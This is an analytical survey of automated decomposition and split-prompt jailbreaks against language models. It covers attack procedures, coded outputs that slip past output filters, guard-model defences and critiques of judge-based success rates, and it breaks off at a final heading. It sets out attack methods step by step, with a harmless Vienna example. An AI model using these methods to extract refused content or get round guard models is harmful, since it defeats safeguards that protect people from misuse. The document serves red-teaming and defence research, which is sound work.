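# Automated decomposition attacks: splitting a refused request into innocuous sub-questions

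## What a decomposition attack is and how it runs

A decomposition attack is a method for getting a language model to give, in pieces, an answer it would refuse to give whole. The attacker splits the refused request into smaller questions that look harmless, asks the model each one separately, and combines the replies elsewhere. In the automated form, a second language model does the splitting and combining, so the human supplies little beyond the request. The model under attack, called the target model, is a capable system trained for safety. The attacker model, which runs the attack, is usually weaker and does not refuse. The decomposer is the component that writes the sub-questions, and the composer builds a final answer from the replies. Often one model does both jobs under different instructions.

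### Refusals, guard models and jailbreaks

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. The main method, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and further training makes the kinds they rate well more likely. For years, models were mostly trained either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the prompt seemed to be for. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), showed that this approach is brittle. The company's o3 model fully answered one technical question but refused another that asked for the same information and looked more malicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so an unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. A model trained this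 way can also give general guidance without the operational detail. This is one form of partial refusal, a reply that declines part of a question or adds warnings but still gives some information. Models are not very consistent in choosing between complying, refusing and partially refusing. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) found that minor paraphrases could change a model's behaviour on the same underlying task.

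A guard model is a separate classifier that runs alongside the target model and labels prompts or answers safe or unsafe, so that the operator can block whatever it flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes input classifiers, which check the prompt, from output classifiers, which check the answer alone, and exchange classifiers, which check the answer together with its prompt. Its production design screens all traffic with a classifier that takes little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that takes more. This design flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Hired testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past it and found no single method that drew answers to all eight test questions in the detail an unguarded model would give.

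Those testers were looking for a jailbreak, a prompting strategy that gets a model to produce the harmful output its safeguards should prevent. Resistance to jailbreaks now varies widely between companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the safety organisation FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks against four leading models in July 2026. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an estimated cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even when experts assembled the jailbreaks by hand. The test used fixed prompts within a single conversation, so it has little bearing on an attack spread over several conversations,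 none of which contains a forbidden request.

### The procedure

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines a decomposition attack as one in which the attacker splits a harmful intent into a sequence of sub-requests that together accomplish it, while no single one does. Real attacks sometimes fall short of this ideal, for instance when a decomposer produces a "sub-question" that repeats the original request.

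The fullest statement of the procedure comes from Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. The attacker starts with a refused question *q*, a number of rounds *k* and a number of sub-questions per round *m*, where *k* times *m* must stay within the number of queries the attacker can afford. The attacker also gives the attacker model three sets of worked examples, which demonstrate how to split a question, how to extract the useful part of a reply, and how to combine partial answers. A store of findings, *h*, begins empty. Then:

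1. The attacker model receives *q* and the current contents of *h*, and writes *m* sub-questions.
2. Each sub-question goes to the target. Guard models may check the question on its way in and the answer on its way out, and if one of them objects, the attacker gets nothing back.
3. From each reply that does arrive, the attacker model extracts the part relevant to both the sub-question and *q*. Replies tend to be long and mostly beside the point.
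4. The sub-question and its extracted answer go into *h*.
5. After *m* sub-questions a new round begins at step 1, now with a fuller *h*.
6. After *k* rounds the attacker model receives *q* together with everything in *h* and composes the final answer.

The choice of *k* and *m* determines how much the attack can adapt to the answers it receives. With a single round, the attacker fixes all sub-questions in advance, which is called static decomposition. With one sub-question per round, the attacker model chooses each question after reading the earlier answers, which is called adaptive decomposition. In the conference version of their work, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) used an intermediate setup with two rounds of three sub-questions. They used small open models such as Mistral-7B-Instruct to attack models with around 70 billion parameters. The attack often finished before using all six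 queries.

Every sub-question has to be self-contained, because the target receives it in a fresh conversation that includes none of the others. A common failure in these experiments was a sub-question that referred to material the target had never received, so the target could only reply that it needed more context.

Other researchers run simpler versions. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reduces the attack to three steps: split the task, collect the target's answer to each part, and combine the answers. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) uses exactly five questions for each of 600 harmful intents and keeps the decomposer and composer the same for every target, so that differences in the final answers come only from the target models.

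### A harmless example

Suppose a developer forbids a target model to name Vienna but places no other restriction on it. An attacker wants to know the city where the European powers met in 1814 and 1815 to redraw the continent's borders. The attacker model cannot answer the question, and the target model refuses to.

An example attack has two rounds of two questions each. In the first round, the attacker model sends the target two questions in separate conversations: which river runs through the city where the powers met, and at what latitude that city lies. The target returns a paragraph about the Danube and its shipping, and a latitude of about 48 degrees north. The attacker model discards the shipping details and stores "Danube" and "48° N". These two facts leave four sizeable candidates: Ulm, Linz, Vienna and Bratislava.

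In the second round, the attacker model therefore generates sub-questions to distinguish the four cities. The first is when the city's university was founded, and the target answers 1365. The second is on what date the delegates signed their final act, and the target answers 9 June 1815, which is correct but doesn't narrow down the cities. The composer now has the refused question and four stored facts. It outputs "Vienna" because that is the only one of the four cities with a university that old.

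The target never printed the forbidden name, so a guard model searching its answers for that name would have found nothing to block. But the attacker model had to already know which cities lie on the Danube, roughly how far north each one is, and how old their universities are. Without that knowledge, it could not have identified the city from the target's four correct answers. A static version of the attack would also have had to include the university question before anyone knew that the river and the latitude would leave four candidates.

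### Reassembly outside or inside the target

Decomposition attacks are easy to confuse with split-prompt attacks, which also cut requests into pieces. In a split-prompt attack, the pieces are fragments of one harmful prompt, and the target model puts them back together. In the Vienna case, the attacker would split the forbidden question into meaningless fragments, send them all in one message, and instruct the target to join them and answer the result. Cunningham and colleagues call these reconstruction attacks and give an example in which the fragments sit in separate functions of a computer program. DrAttack, a 2024 method, is another split-prompt attack.

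What a defender can detect depends on where the answer is reassembled. A successful split-prompt attack ends with the target writing out the forbidden answer, so an output classifier can detect it unless the attacker also disguises the output. Cunningham and colleagues found that such attacks often become detectable once the model starts to respond. The same holds for jailbreaks that escalate gradually over a long conversation, since they also aim for a forbidden output. In a decomposition attack, the forbidden answer exists only on the attacker's side.

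Glukhov and colleagues formally distinguish two kinds of adversary. A "security adversary" succeeds if the target produces an output from a forbidden set. An "inferential adversary" succeeds to the extent that the target's replies raise its confidence in a forbidden answer. A model that never produces a forbidden output, and so is secure against the first adversary, can still reveal a great deal to the second. Usage elsewhere is looser, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists breaking a task into innocuous subtasks as one jailbreaking strategy among several. Better resistance to trick prompts does not by itself prevent decomposition attacks, because the attacker does not need to trick the target.

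The same point applies to any safeguard that judges only the current request, which *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) calls stateless. An attacker and a geography student may send the same question about the Danube. However well the safeguard classifies single requests, it can't deny the attacker that piece of information without also refusing the student.

### Where the idea came from

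Splitting questions began as an ordinary way to get better answers. Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, worked with systems that could answer what H. L. Mencken's profession was and who Albert Camus was, but struggled with what profession the two men shared. They trained one model to break such questions into parts, then had a second answer the parts and a third combine the answers. This raised the score for word overlap with the correct answer from 77.0 to 80.1 on a standard test of questions that draw on two separate texts, and by 10 or 11 points on two harder versions.

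In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) added the feature that would matter most for attackers by having their model answer each sub-question in an isolated context. They did this because a model that sees the whole question may slant its intermediate steps toward an answer the question hints at. Accuracy across four multiple-choice tests was 81.8%, below the 86.0% the model reached when it reasoned step by step in one context but above the 79.7% it reached when it answered directly after seeing examples. In an attack, the same isolation hides the purpose of the questions from the target. Glukhov and colleagues adapted many of their decomposition examples from this work.

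The security argument also dates from 2023, when Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues observed in *LLM Censorship* that any complex text *w* consists of simpler expressions and a structure *S* that arranges them: *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ). A user who knows *S* can request each expression in a separate conversation and then assemble *w* themselves. The paper calls these requests "Mosaic Prompts". The filter can check that each expression is permissible, but it has no access to the structure or the other expressions. Glukhov and colleagues credit Isaac Asimov with a very similar loophole in his Three Laws of Robotics, where several robots each perform an innocent-looking step and together poison a human.

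They also acknowledged that the attack is useful only when the pieces contain information the user lacks and the user still knows how to fit them together. A model that will print single letters of the alphabet has, in a sense, permitted every text, but this doesn't help a user, who must already have the text to know which letters to request. They concluded that the practical risk needs to be judged case by case. Their extreme case avoids this problem by having the target model do all the work. Even if the model were permitted only two outputs, a user could have it convert a forbidden text into binary code and report one digit per conversation. This would work only if checks on the instructions themselves were limited and the model followed such instructions reliably, which they doubted GPT-4 could do at the time.

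Automated attacks followed in 2024. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, observed that many malicious tasks combine parts that are hard but benign with parts that are easy but malicious. An attacker can give the hard parts to a leading model and the easy ones to a weak model that does not refuse. This relaxes the 2023 argument considerably, since not every piece has to be harmless. In their automated version, the weak model proposes harmless tasks related to the original, the leading model solves them, and the weak model attempts the original task using those solutions as context. The solutions may serve more as worked examples than as components. At the same time, Glukhov and colleagues developed a procedure that aimed at knowledge instead of finished products, and it extracted more knowledge than a standard automated jailbreak did.

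### What counts as success

Experiments on these attacks measure three things: whether the target answers the sub-questions, whether the recombined answer is right, and whether the attacker gained anything. A high score on one implies little about the others.

Researchers can count answered sub-questions directly by recording refusals, partial refusals and guard-model flags. In the Vienna example, the target answered all four sub-questions, and the count would have been the same if the composer had then guessed Bratislava.

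Correctness is harder to establish. Many experiments report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests scored as fulfilled. The scorer is often a judge model, a language model used to assess whether the attack's output fulfils the request, and it may pass an answer that is fluent and detailed but wrong. Where correct answers are known in advance, researchers can measure the jailbreak tax, the loss of correctness in answers obtained by an attack compared with answers obtained without one, which can be large. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a hard science test using two attacks that fragment requests and disguise outputs, and accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

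Misuse uplift is the attacker model's success rate with the target's help minus its success rate alone. Jones and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 70B, with help from Claude 3 Opus, could produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. A human designed the split, and GPT-4 judged the results. The pair succeeded 43% of the time and Llama alone about 3%, an uplift of roughly 40 percentage points. If the attacker model in the Vienna example had already known that historians call the meeting the Congress of Vienna, the target would have answered all four sub-questions and the final answer would have been correct, but the uplift would have been zero.

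## Split prompts that the target model reassembles itself

To answer a split prompt usefully, the target model has to recover a meaning that no single fragment carries. A model that can do this should also be able to refuse the prompt, so it is puzzling when it answers instead.

Split prompts seem to work because models usually refuse in their opening words, and splitting can delay the reassembly until the reply is under way. *DrAttack* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how probable the opening words of a refusal were in two families of open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. Whole harmful prompts consistently triggered refusals, while the same prompts in fragments made those opening words much less likely. The paper also argues that a target will easily refuse if the prompt openly instructs it to reassemble the fragments, since it then has to relate them to one another before it answers.

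### Payload splitting

The idea comes from malware, where an attacker splits a malicious program, the payload, into parts that do not trigger a scanner. Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) applied this to language models in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*. They noticed that ChatGPT could store text under a variable name, join strings and carry out instructions in order, much as a computer runs a program. A prompt could therefore define pieces of a request as variables and have the model join them and respond to the result. Models gained these abilities by getting better at following instructions, which also made them vulnerable to this attack.

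Kang and colleagues tried 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product endorsements. An attempt counted as a success only if it passed OpenAI's prompt and output filters and the model's reply was not useless. They report a 92% success rate for splitting, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the scam and product scenarios and three of the five phishing scenarios got through with no attack at all. Splitting could make a difference in only the other 12 scenarios, and it worked in 11 of them. Each working prompt took fewer than ten attempts to write. OpenAI blocked many of the prompts after Kang and colleagues disclosed them, but modified versions still worked when the paper came out.

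The paper also makes a more lasting argument. In general, the only way to find out what a sufficiently complex program does is to run it. If a prompt can act like a program, a filter that checks only the prompt will sometimes be unable to determine what the model will produce.

### DrAttack

DrAttack automated the cutting and made the reassembly less conspicuous. It has three stages:

1. **Decomposition.** GPT-4 parses the harmful request grammatically and merges neighbouring words into phrases, which it labels by their role in the sentence.
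2. **Implicit reconstruction.** GPT-4 writes a harmless request with the same grammatical form. The prompt demonstrates how the harmless phrases fit together and what a full answer looks like, then supplies the harmful phrases in the same format. The target continues the pattern without any direct instruction to rebuild the request.
3. **Synonym search.** A random search replaces nouns and verbs with synonyms and favours the versions whose answers come closest in meaning to what the attacker wants.

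Li and colleagues tested nine target models on the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Each attack took about 15 queries. A GPT model and human raters scored the answers. The last column shows the human-rated score of the best of six earlier attacks.

| Target model | DrAttack, GPT judge | DrAttack, human raters | Best earlier attack, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
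| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78% | 84% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 63% | 80% | 15% |
| Claude 1 | 48% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 2 | 27% | 26% | 11% |
| Gemini Pro | 79% | 80% | 52% |
| Vicuna 7B | 82% | 98% | 96% |
| Vicuna 13B | 63% | 80% | 95% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 37% | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62% | 44% | 42% |

The advantage is large on most of the commercial models but mostly disappears on the open ones, where an attacker can also use methods that need access to a model's internals.

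These percentages probably overstate what an attacker would gain. The raters were asked whether a text was harmful, dangerous, toxic or unsafe, and one "yes" was enough for a success. The example of a harmful answer they saw beforehand was a list of generic steps, one of which used "broccoli" to stand for program code. An 80% score on GPT-4 therefore means that GPT-4 usually wrote something objectionable, which is a much lower bar than usable instructions. The GPT judge's lower score of 63% partly reflects answers that ended in a disclaimer. Claude 2's human-rated score is 26% in the paper's main results and 64% in an appendix.

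The success rate also depended on the choice of requests. On GPT-4, it was only 24% for 50 requests from MasterKey, a collection whose sentences are built differently from AdvBench's. It was 50% for ten long requests from a third collection.

Li and colleagues also ran ablations, removing or changing one part of the method at a time to measure its contribution. Cutting and reassembly accounted for most of the success, and the synonym search added less. Success was highest when the harmless example was close in meaning to the harmful request. This fits the timing explanation, since a close example gives the target a harmless pattern to continue. The attack tended to fail when a single explicit phrase revealed the request and had no milder synonym.

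### Evidence from newer models

The newest models that Li and colleagues attacked date from 2024. They report success rates of 73% on GPT-4 Turbo, 77% on GPT-4o and 70% on GPT-4o mini. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) later compared 19 attacks under common rules on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, but the 19 do not include payload splitting or DrAttack.

Luo and Han's results give some idea of how poorly old success rates predict new ones. In 2024, ReNeLLM, which rewrites a harmful prompt and places it inside another task, had a 15% success rate on GPT-4, the highest of the attacks compared with DrAttack. Luo and Han allowed it 80 attempts per request and counted a request as fulfilled if any attempt worked. Its success rate was then 87% on GPT-4o but only 12% on Claude Sonnet 4, where repeating the plain harmful request 80 times reached 9%. An attack that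 disguises the request as a code-completion task, which is somewhat similar to payload splitting, reached 97% on GPT-4o and 24% on Claude Sonnet 4 within 36 attempts. DrAttack's success rate on a current model could be far above or far below its 2024 figures, depending on the developer and the number of attempts.

More recent work uses pictures. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) describes a 2023 attack that printed a harmful instruction as images and cut it into fragments, leaving the target model to join them. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach. A small language model breaks the harmful request into three sub-questions, and software prints each one as a picture. The three pictures go into a grid with nine others of unrelated quiz questions. The accompanying message identifies the three relevant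 pictures and asks the target for a single answer to all of them. The pieces are whole questions, as in a decomposition attack, but the target receives them together and combines them itself.

With a single attempt at each of 750 harmful requests, the success rate ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 64% for GPT-4.1 mini. With five attempts per request, the rate for three open Qwen3-VL models rose from 48–58% to 75–83%. All six targets were small or mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025, so the experiment doesn't show how the largest models would respond.

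Chen and colleagues used the three Qwen models to test how the number of pieces affects success. One piece means the original request, undivided.

| Target model | One piece | Two pieces | Three pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 12% | 38% | 48% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9% | 38% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 22% | 55% | 58% |

Splitting the prompt in two produces most of the gain, adding 26 to 33 percentage points. A third piece adds another 3 to 15 points, with the smallest increase on the largest model. Chen and colleagues state that using more than three pieces brought no further gain, but they report no figures beyond three.

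The experiment changes both the number of pieces and their wording, so it can't show that division alone defeats the safety training. The sub-questions were meant to be less direct than the original request, while the undivided request kept its harmful wording. Some of the jump from one piece to two may therefore come from milder language. A fairer control would be a single request reworded as mildly as the pieces.

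When the same sub-questions and quiz questions were sent as ordinary text, success fell to between 12% and 20%, so much of the attack's strength on these models comes from the pictures. Chen and colleagues attribute this to safety training that covers typed text better than text in images. Without any quiz questions, the attack still succeeded 31% of the time on the smallest model and 27% on the middle one, although they describe it as ineffective in that case. On the largest model, the quiz questions made almost no difference, with 57% success without them and 58% with nine.

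### Filtering the output

Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2024 that output filters could greatly limit both payload splitting and DrAttack, because the target still writes out the harmful answer. They did not test this, and the evidence available at the time was discouraging. The attacks by Kang and colleagues had passed both OpenAI's input and output filters. When Li and colleagues ran OpenAI's Moderation tool over DrAttack's outputs, the success rate fell only slightly. But these filters were weak for the purpose. Kang and colleagues suspected that OpenAI did not count scams as malicious, since its filters never flagged them. The Moderation tool sorted text into eleven categories, such as violence, hate speech and harassment, and many requests for harmful instructions may not have fitted any of them.

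The picture experiment unintentionally tested a more suitable filter, one that checks the target's answers. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful when a classifier with 7 billion parameters labelled the target's answer unsafe, so an operator who ran the same classifier on every answer would have blocked every successful attack. The operator would also have blocked some harmless answers, but the experiment does not measure how many. The guard models they tested checked only the input. OpenAI's current Moderation tool flagged none of the attacks, and the two stronger guards flagged at most 15%.

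Other work supports moving the check later. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes how a guard model can pass a malicious prompt as safe but flag it once it also has the reply. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such safeguards, predicts that input guards will struggle with DrAttack and calls output guards a crucial last line of defence. However, Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that commercial providers rarely used output filters because users would have to wait for the model to finish its answer and for the filter to check it.

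A harder problem is that the attacker can ask for the answer in code. Glukhov and colleagues proved in 2023 that a filter that checks only the output cannot prevent this in general. The user and the model can share a code that turns forbidden texts into permitted ones. To get round the ban on naming Vienna, an attacker might list a dozen cities and pair each with another, with Prague standing for Vienna. The target then answers "Prague", which could be either a plain answer or a coded one. Because any permitted text could be the coded form of a forbidden one, the filter can exclude coded answers only by blocking everything. The proof assumes that the model can apply any such code correctly. Models often made mistakes at this in 2023, although access to a tool that runs programs helps.

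Anthropic's older safeguard used separate classifiers for prompts and outputs. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers got past the prompt classifier by scattering a request through harmless material, and past the output classifier by disguising the reply, for example with innocuous names for sensitive chemicals. This is payload splitting with an added code, and it worked against a safeguard on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from 2025. The idea behind the 2023 attack has therefore carried over to newer models, though there is no reason to expect the original 92%. The disguise usually reduces accuracy, but the loss varied enough between attacks that Cunningham and colleagues concluded attackers could probably find ones that lose less.

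Their remedy was the exchange classifier, which in the Vienna case would receive the list of paired cities as well as the word "Prague". The 2023 proof depends on the filter not having the code, so it does not apply directly when the code is in the prompt. The classifier also checks the reply in batches as the model generates it, which removes most of the delay that Li and colleagues described.

In tests with hired attackers, the older safeguard had 13 serious breaches in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000. A breach was serious if one attack got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Two breaches are too few to establish much, since only about four would be expected at the older safeguard's rate. The evidence is stronger with the addition of two later versions that also check the whole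 exchange. Together, the three systems had 8 serious breaches in about 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. The comparison is still loose because the protected models, test questions and payments to attackers changed between rounds.

The counts also cover every kind of attack, with no separate figure for split prompts, and every test question concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The hired attackers were not the strongest ones, either. None of their attacks on one of the later versions drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

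## Success rates scored by a judge model

Many published success rates for decomposition attacks come from a judge model, which uses a written rubric to score the attack's final text as a response to the original harmful request. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, both from 2024, are two widely used lists of such requests. HarmBench covers areas such as chemical weapons, cybercrime and misinformation, while StrongREJECT includes illegal goods, violence and non-violent crimes. The judge usually has no correct answer to compare the text with, and nobody tests whether the resulting instructions work.

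### How the rubric sets the figure

The loosest rule counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared this rule with two others on eight jailbreaks and three open models. One jailbreak translates a request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, then translates the reply back into English. It succeeded 96.0% of the time under the loosest rule, 62.7% according to a classifier trained on human preferences, and 2.7% when a Qwen3 model applied StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. Of the 50 final replies from one target, 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or giving any help.

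The Qwen3 judge was not always the strictest of the three. DeepInception, a jailbreak that hides the request in layers of fiction, scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the Qwen3 judge.

StrongREJECT's instructions ask the judge for three things: whether the reply is a refusal (*r* = 1 if so, otherwise 0), how specific it is (*s*, from 1 to 5) and how convincing it is (*c*, also from 1 to 5). The score is

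(1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8,

so a refusal gets 0, and a reply with top marks for both qualities gets 1. Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success. The formula has no term for correctness. The nearest thing to it is *c*, and a wrong answer can be very convincing.

*The Trojan Knowledge* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a four-level rubric instead of a formula. For the forbidden question about Vienna, for example, "I can't help with that" would be a refusal. "A historic European city" would be vacuous, because it addresses the question but is too vague to use. "Somewhere on the Danube, either Vienna or Bratislava" would be a partial success, and a detailed paragraph naming Vienna would be a full success. A judge model that lacked the historical facts would also give the top level to an equally detailed paragraph naming Bratislava.

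A success rate can change a lot depending on which of the judge's ratings count as success. Wei and colleagues ran ActorBreaker, a jailbreak that escalates over several turns, against Gemini 2.5 Pro on HarmBench requests. The judge rated 32.5% of the results full successes, 11.9% partial, 18.3% vacuous and 37.3% refusals. The success rate is 33% if only full successes count and 63% if everything except refusals counts.

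### Speak Easy: splitting and translating

*SPEAK EASY* (Chan, Ri and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to imitate a user with no technical skill. The target model itself splits the request into three sub-questions. Software translates each sub-question into six languages, including English, and translates the target's 18 answers back. Two small models trained for the purpose rate how actionable and how informative each answer is. The attack then keeps the best answer to each sub-question and joins the three.

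Speak Easy doesn't use a composer to write a final text, so apart from the translation, the judge scores only the target's own answers. Its results are therefore better evidence of what a target provides than results from attacks in which a second model writes the final text.

Chan and colleagues also varied the number of sub-questions and languages separately, which shows how much each contributes. These are the success rates on GPT-4o for HarmBench's 200 standard requests, with GPT-4o also serving as the judge:

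| | English only | Six languages |
|---|---|---|
| Request undivided | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Three sub-questions | 43.0% | 56.0% |

Decomposition accounts for most of the gain, adding 30.5 percentage points to the success rate in English and 44.5 points in six languages. Translation does not raise the success rate of the undivided request, but it adds 13 points when the request is split.

Some of those 13 points may come from having more answers to choose from, rather than from translation. The attack gets six answers to every sub-question, one in each language, and keeps the best. When Chan and colleagues picked one of the six at random instead, the success rate fell to 49.5%. They did not test picking the best of six English answers, which would have separated the two effects.

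The experiment also shows that a split request can avoid refusal and still fail. GPT-4o refused 81% of the undivided requests in six languages but only 1.5% of the requests split into three. The judge passed 56% of the split requests. For roughly four requests in ten, the target answered but the combined text did not pass.

Chan and colleagues proposed a second measure, HarmScore, which is the geometric mean of a text's ratings for actionability and informativeness, with refusals set to zero. HarmScore and the success rate can move in opposite directions. Going from three sub-questions to five raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 56% to 69% but lowered HarmScore from 0.78 to 0.73, possibly because the extra sub-questions brought in irrelevant material. The two measures also disagree about whether the attack works better on general or medical requests. GPT-4o's success rate was 68% on AdvBench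 and 37% on a list of harmful medical requests, but its HarmScore was slightly higher on the medical list, at 0.74 compared with 0.72.

The full attack raised the average success rate across four lists of requests from 9% to 56% on GPT-4o, from 5% to 36% on Qwen2 72B and from 14% to 36% on Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024, is the newest target in the study.

### The three-agent attack

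*Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together* (Srivastav and Zhang, 2025) divides the work among three roles. A decomposer writes all the sub-questions in advance, an answerer answers them one at a time, and a composer writes the final text from the answers and the original harmful request. Srivastav and Zhang used one safety-trained model for all three roles so that the result could not be attributed to an unrestricted model doing the harmful part.

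The attack's success rates on AdvBench's 520 requests ranged from 77.5% for Vicuna 7B to 95.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo across six models. Sending the same models the plain requests succeeded 4% to 26% of the time. Five repeat runs per model gave similar results, with standard deviations between 2 and 3 points.

The judge, Mixtral 8x7B, used a very generous rubric that counted a text as a success if it addressed the request in any way, even as fiction, as an educational explanation or with disclaimers. Only refusals and completely unrelated texts counted as failures. The rubric therefore combines vacuous, partial and full success from the four-level scale into one category.

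Wei and colleagues later re-ran the attack with the stricter rubric, which shows roughly how much the choice of rubric matters. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, on 126 HarmBench requests, their judge rated 78.6% of results as full successes, 11.9% as partial successes, 4.8% as vacuous texts and 4.8% as refusals. Counting everything but refusals as a success would give about 95%, close to the original headline figure, though the match is partly a coincidence because the targets and requests are different. About one result in six, the partial successes and vacuous texts, would count only under the generous rule.

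A more basic problem with the original experiment is that the harmful content may not have come from the answers to the sub-questions. In one example that Srivastav and Zhang print, ten harmless sub-questions draw ten pieces of ordinary safety advice, but the final text contains harmful specifics that appear in none of the answers. They acknowledge that the composer reinterprets harmless material instead of just joining it together. The composer had the original request, and in this case it seems to have answered it largely from what it learned in training.

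So the 95% may mostly reflect that a model is less likely to refuse when asked to combine existing answers. A useful control would give the composer the harmful request with ten irrelevant answers, but Srivastav and Zhang report none. Because the same model plays every role, the target itself writes the forbidden text, so an output classifier could detect it, as with a split-prompt attack.

The models were small or old even in 2025. The newest were Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Nemo 12B, both from 2024. Srivastav and Zhang did not try the attack on reasoning models such as o1 or DeepSeek-R1, and suggested it might work less well on them.

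### CKA-Agent

Wei and colleagues built CKA-Agent, an adaptive attack that tries another route if one fails. Its attacker model is a version of Qwen3 32B modified to stop refusing. They used the same attacker model when they re-ran the three-agent attack, so in both attacks the target only answers sub-questions and does not write the final text.

They selected requests that call for specialised knowledge. Of these, 126 came from HarmBench and covered chemical and biological weapons and drugs, illegal activities, and cybercrime. The other 162 came from StrongREJECT. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the main judge. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests on which each attack fully succeeded. TAP, included for comparison, repeatedly rewrites one harmful prompt and discards the weaker versions.

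| Target model | Plain request | TAP | Static three-agent attack | CKA-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 82.4% | 79.4% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.2% | 84.9% | 81.8% | 96.8% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 4.8% | 9.5% | 76.2% | 97.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 10.4% | 78.6% | 96.0% |

On the two Gemini models, rewriting a single prompt works slightly better than static decomposition. Decomposition works better on GPT-oss and Claude Haiku 4.5, which resist rewritten prompts much better than the Gemini models do. PAIR, the simpler method that TAP builds on, shows the same pattern, with success rates of 81.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.2% on Claude Haiku 4.5. CKA-Agent scored between 95% and 99% on the StrongREJECT requests, similar to its results on HarmBench.

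Each decomposition attack's success rate barely changes from one target to the next. This may be because harmless-looking sub-questions get past strong and weak refusal training alike, or because the attacker model, which is the same in every row, supplies much of the harmful content. The table is compatible with both explanations, but the second is a serious possibility because the attacker model alone achieved full success on 98 of the 126 requests.

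Wei and colleagues inspected 50 attacks and reported that the composer had added no concepts from outside the collected answers. However, the composer's instructions allowed it to fill in logical connections between those answers. For a technical procedure, these connections may be a large part of what the user was missing.

The comparison between the two attacks is also uneven. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the results, but it also checked during the CKA-Agent attack whether each composed text was good enough. If it wasn't, the attack continued with that feedback, for up to five rounds. The static attack got a single try without feedback. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens this kind of mismatch to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

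Repeated tries also make the judge more likely to wrongly count an attack as a success. Suppose a judge wrongly passes one inadequate text in ten. An attack that cannot fulfil a request then has a 10% chance of being counted as a success with one try, and a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) with five independent tries. The effect on CKA-Agent is probably much smaller, because its success rate typically reached 80% to 95% in the first round.

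Other judges give some idea of how much the setup matters. Wei and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini score the same attacks. These are the full-success rates on Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Judge model | Static three-agent attack | CKA-Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6% | 96.0% | 17 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.6% | 88.1% | 14 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 87.3% | 92.9% | 6 points |

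CKA-Agent leads under every judge, and under GPT-5 mini it is ahead on all four targets by 5 to 9 points. Its advantage seems real, but is largest under the judge that guided CKA-Agent. Wei and colleagues put the variation between judges at about 5%, but on GPT-oss, CKA-Agent's success rate fell from 97.6% to 86.5% when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge.

The paper also reports scores from HarmBench's own classifier, which match those from Gemini 2.5 Flash almost to the last digit at all four levels. This is odd because the classifier normally gives only a yes or a no, so the match is hard to treat as independent confirmation.

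### Agreement with people and correctness

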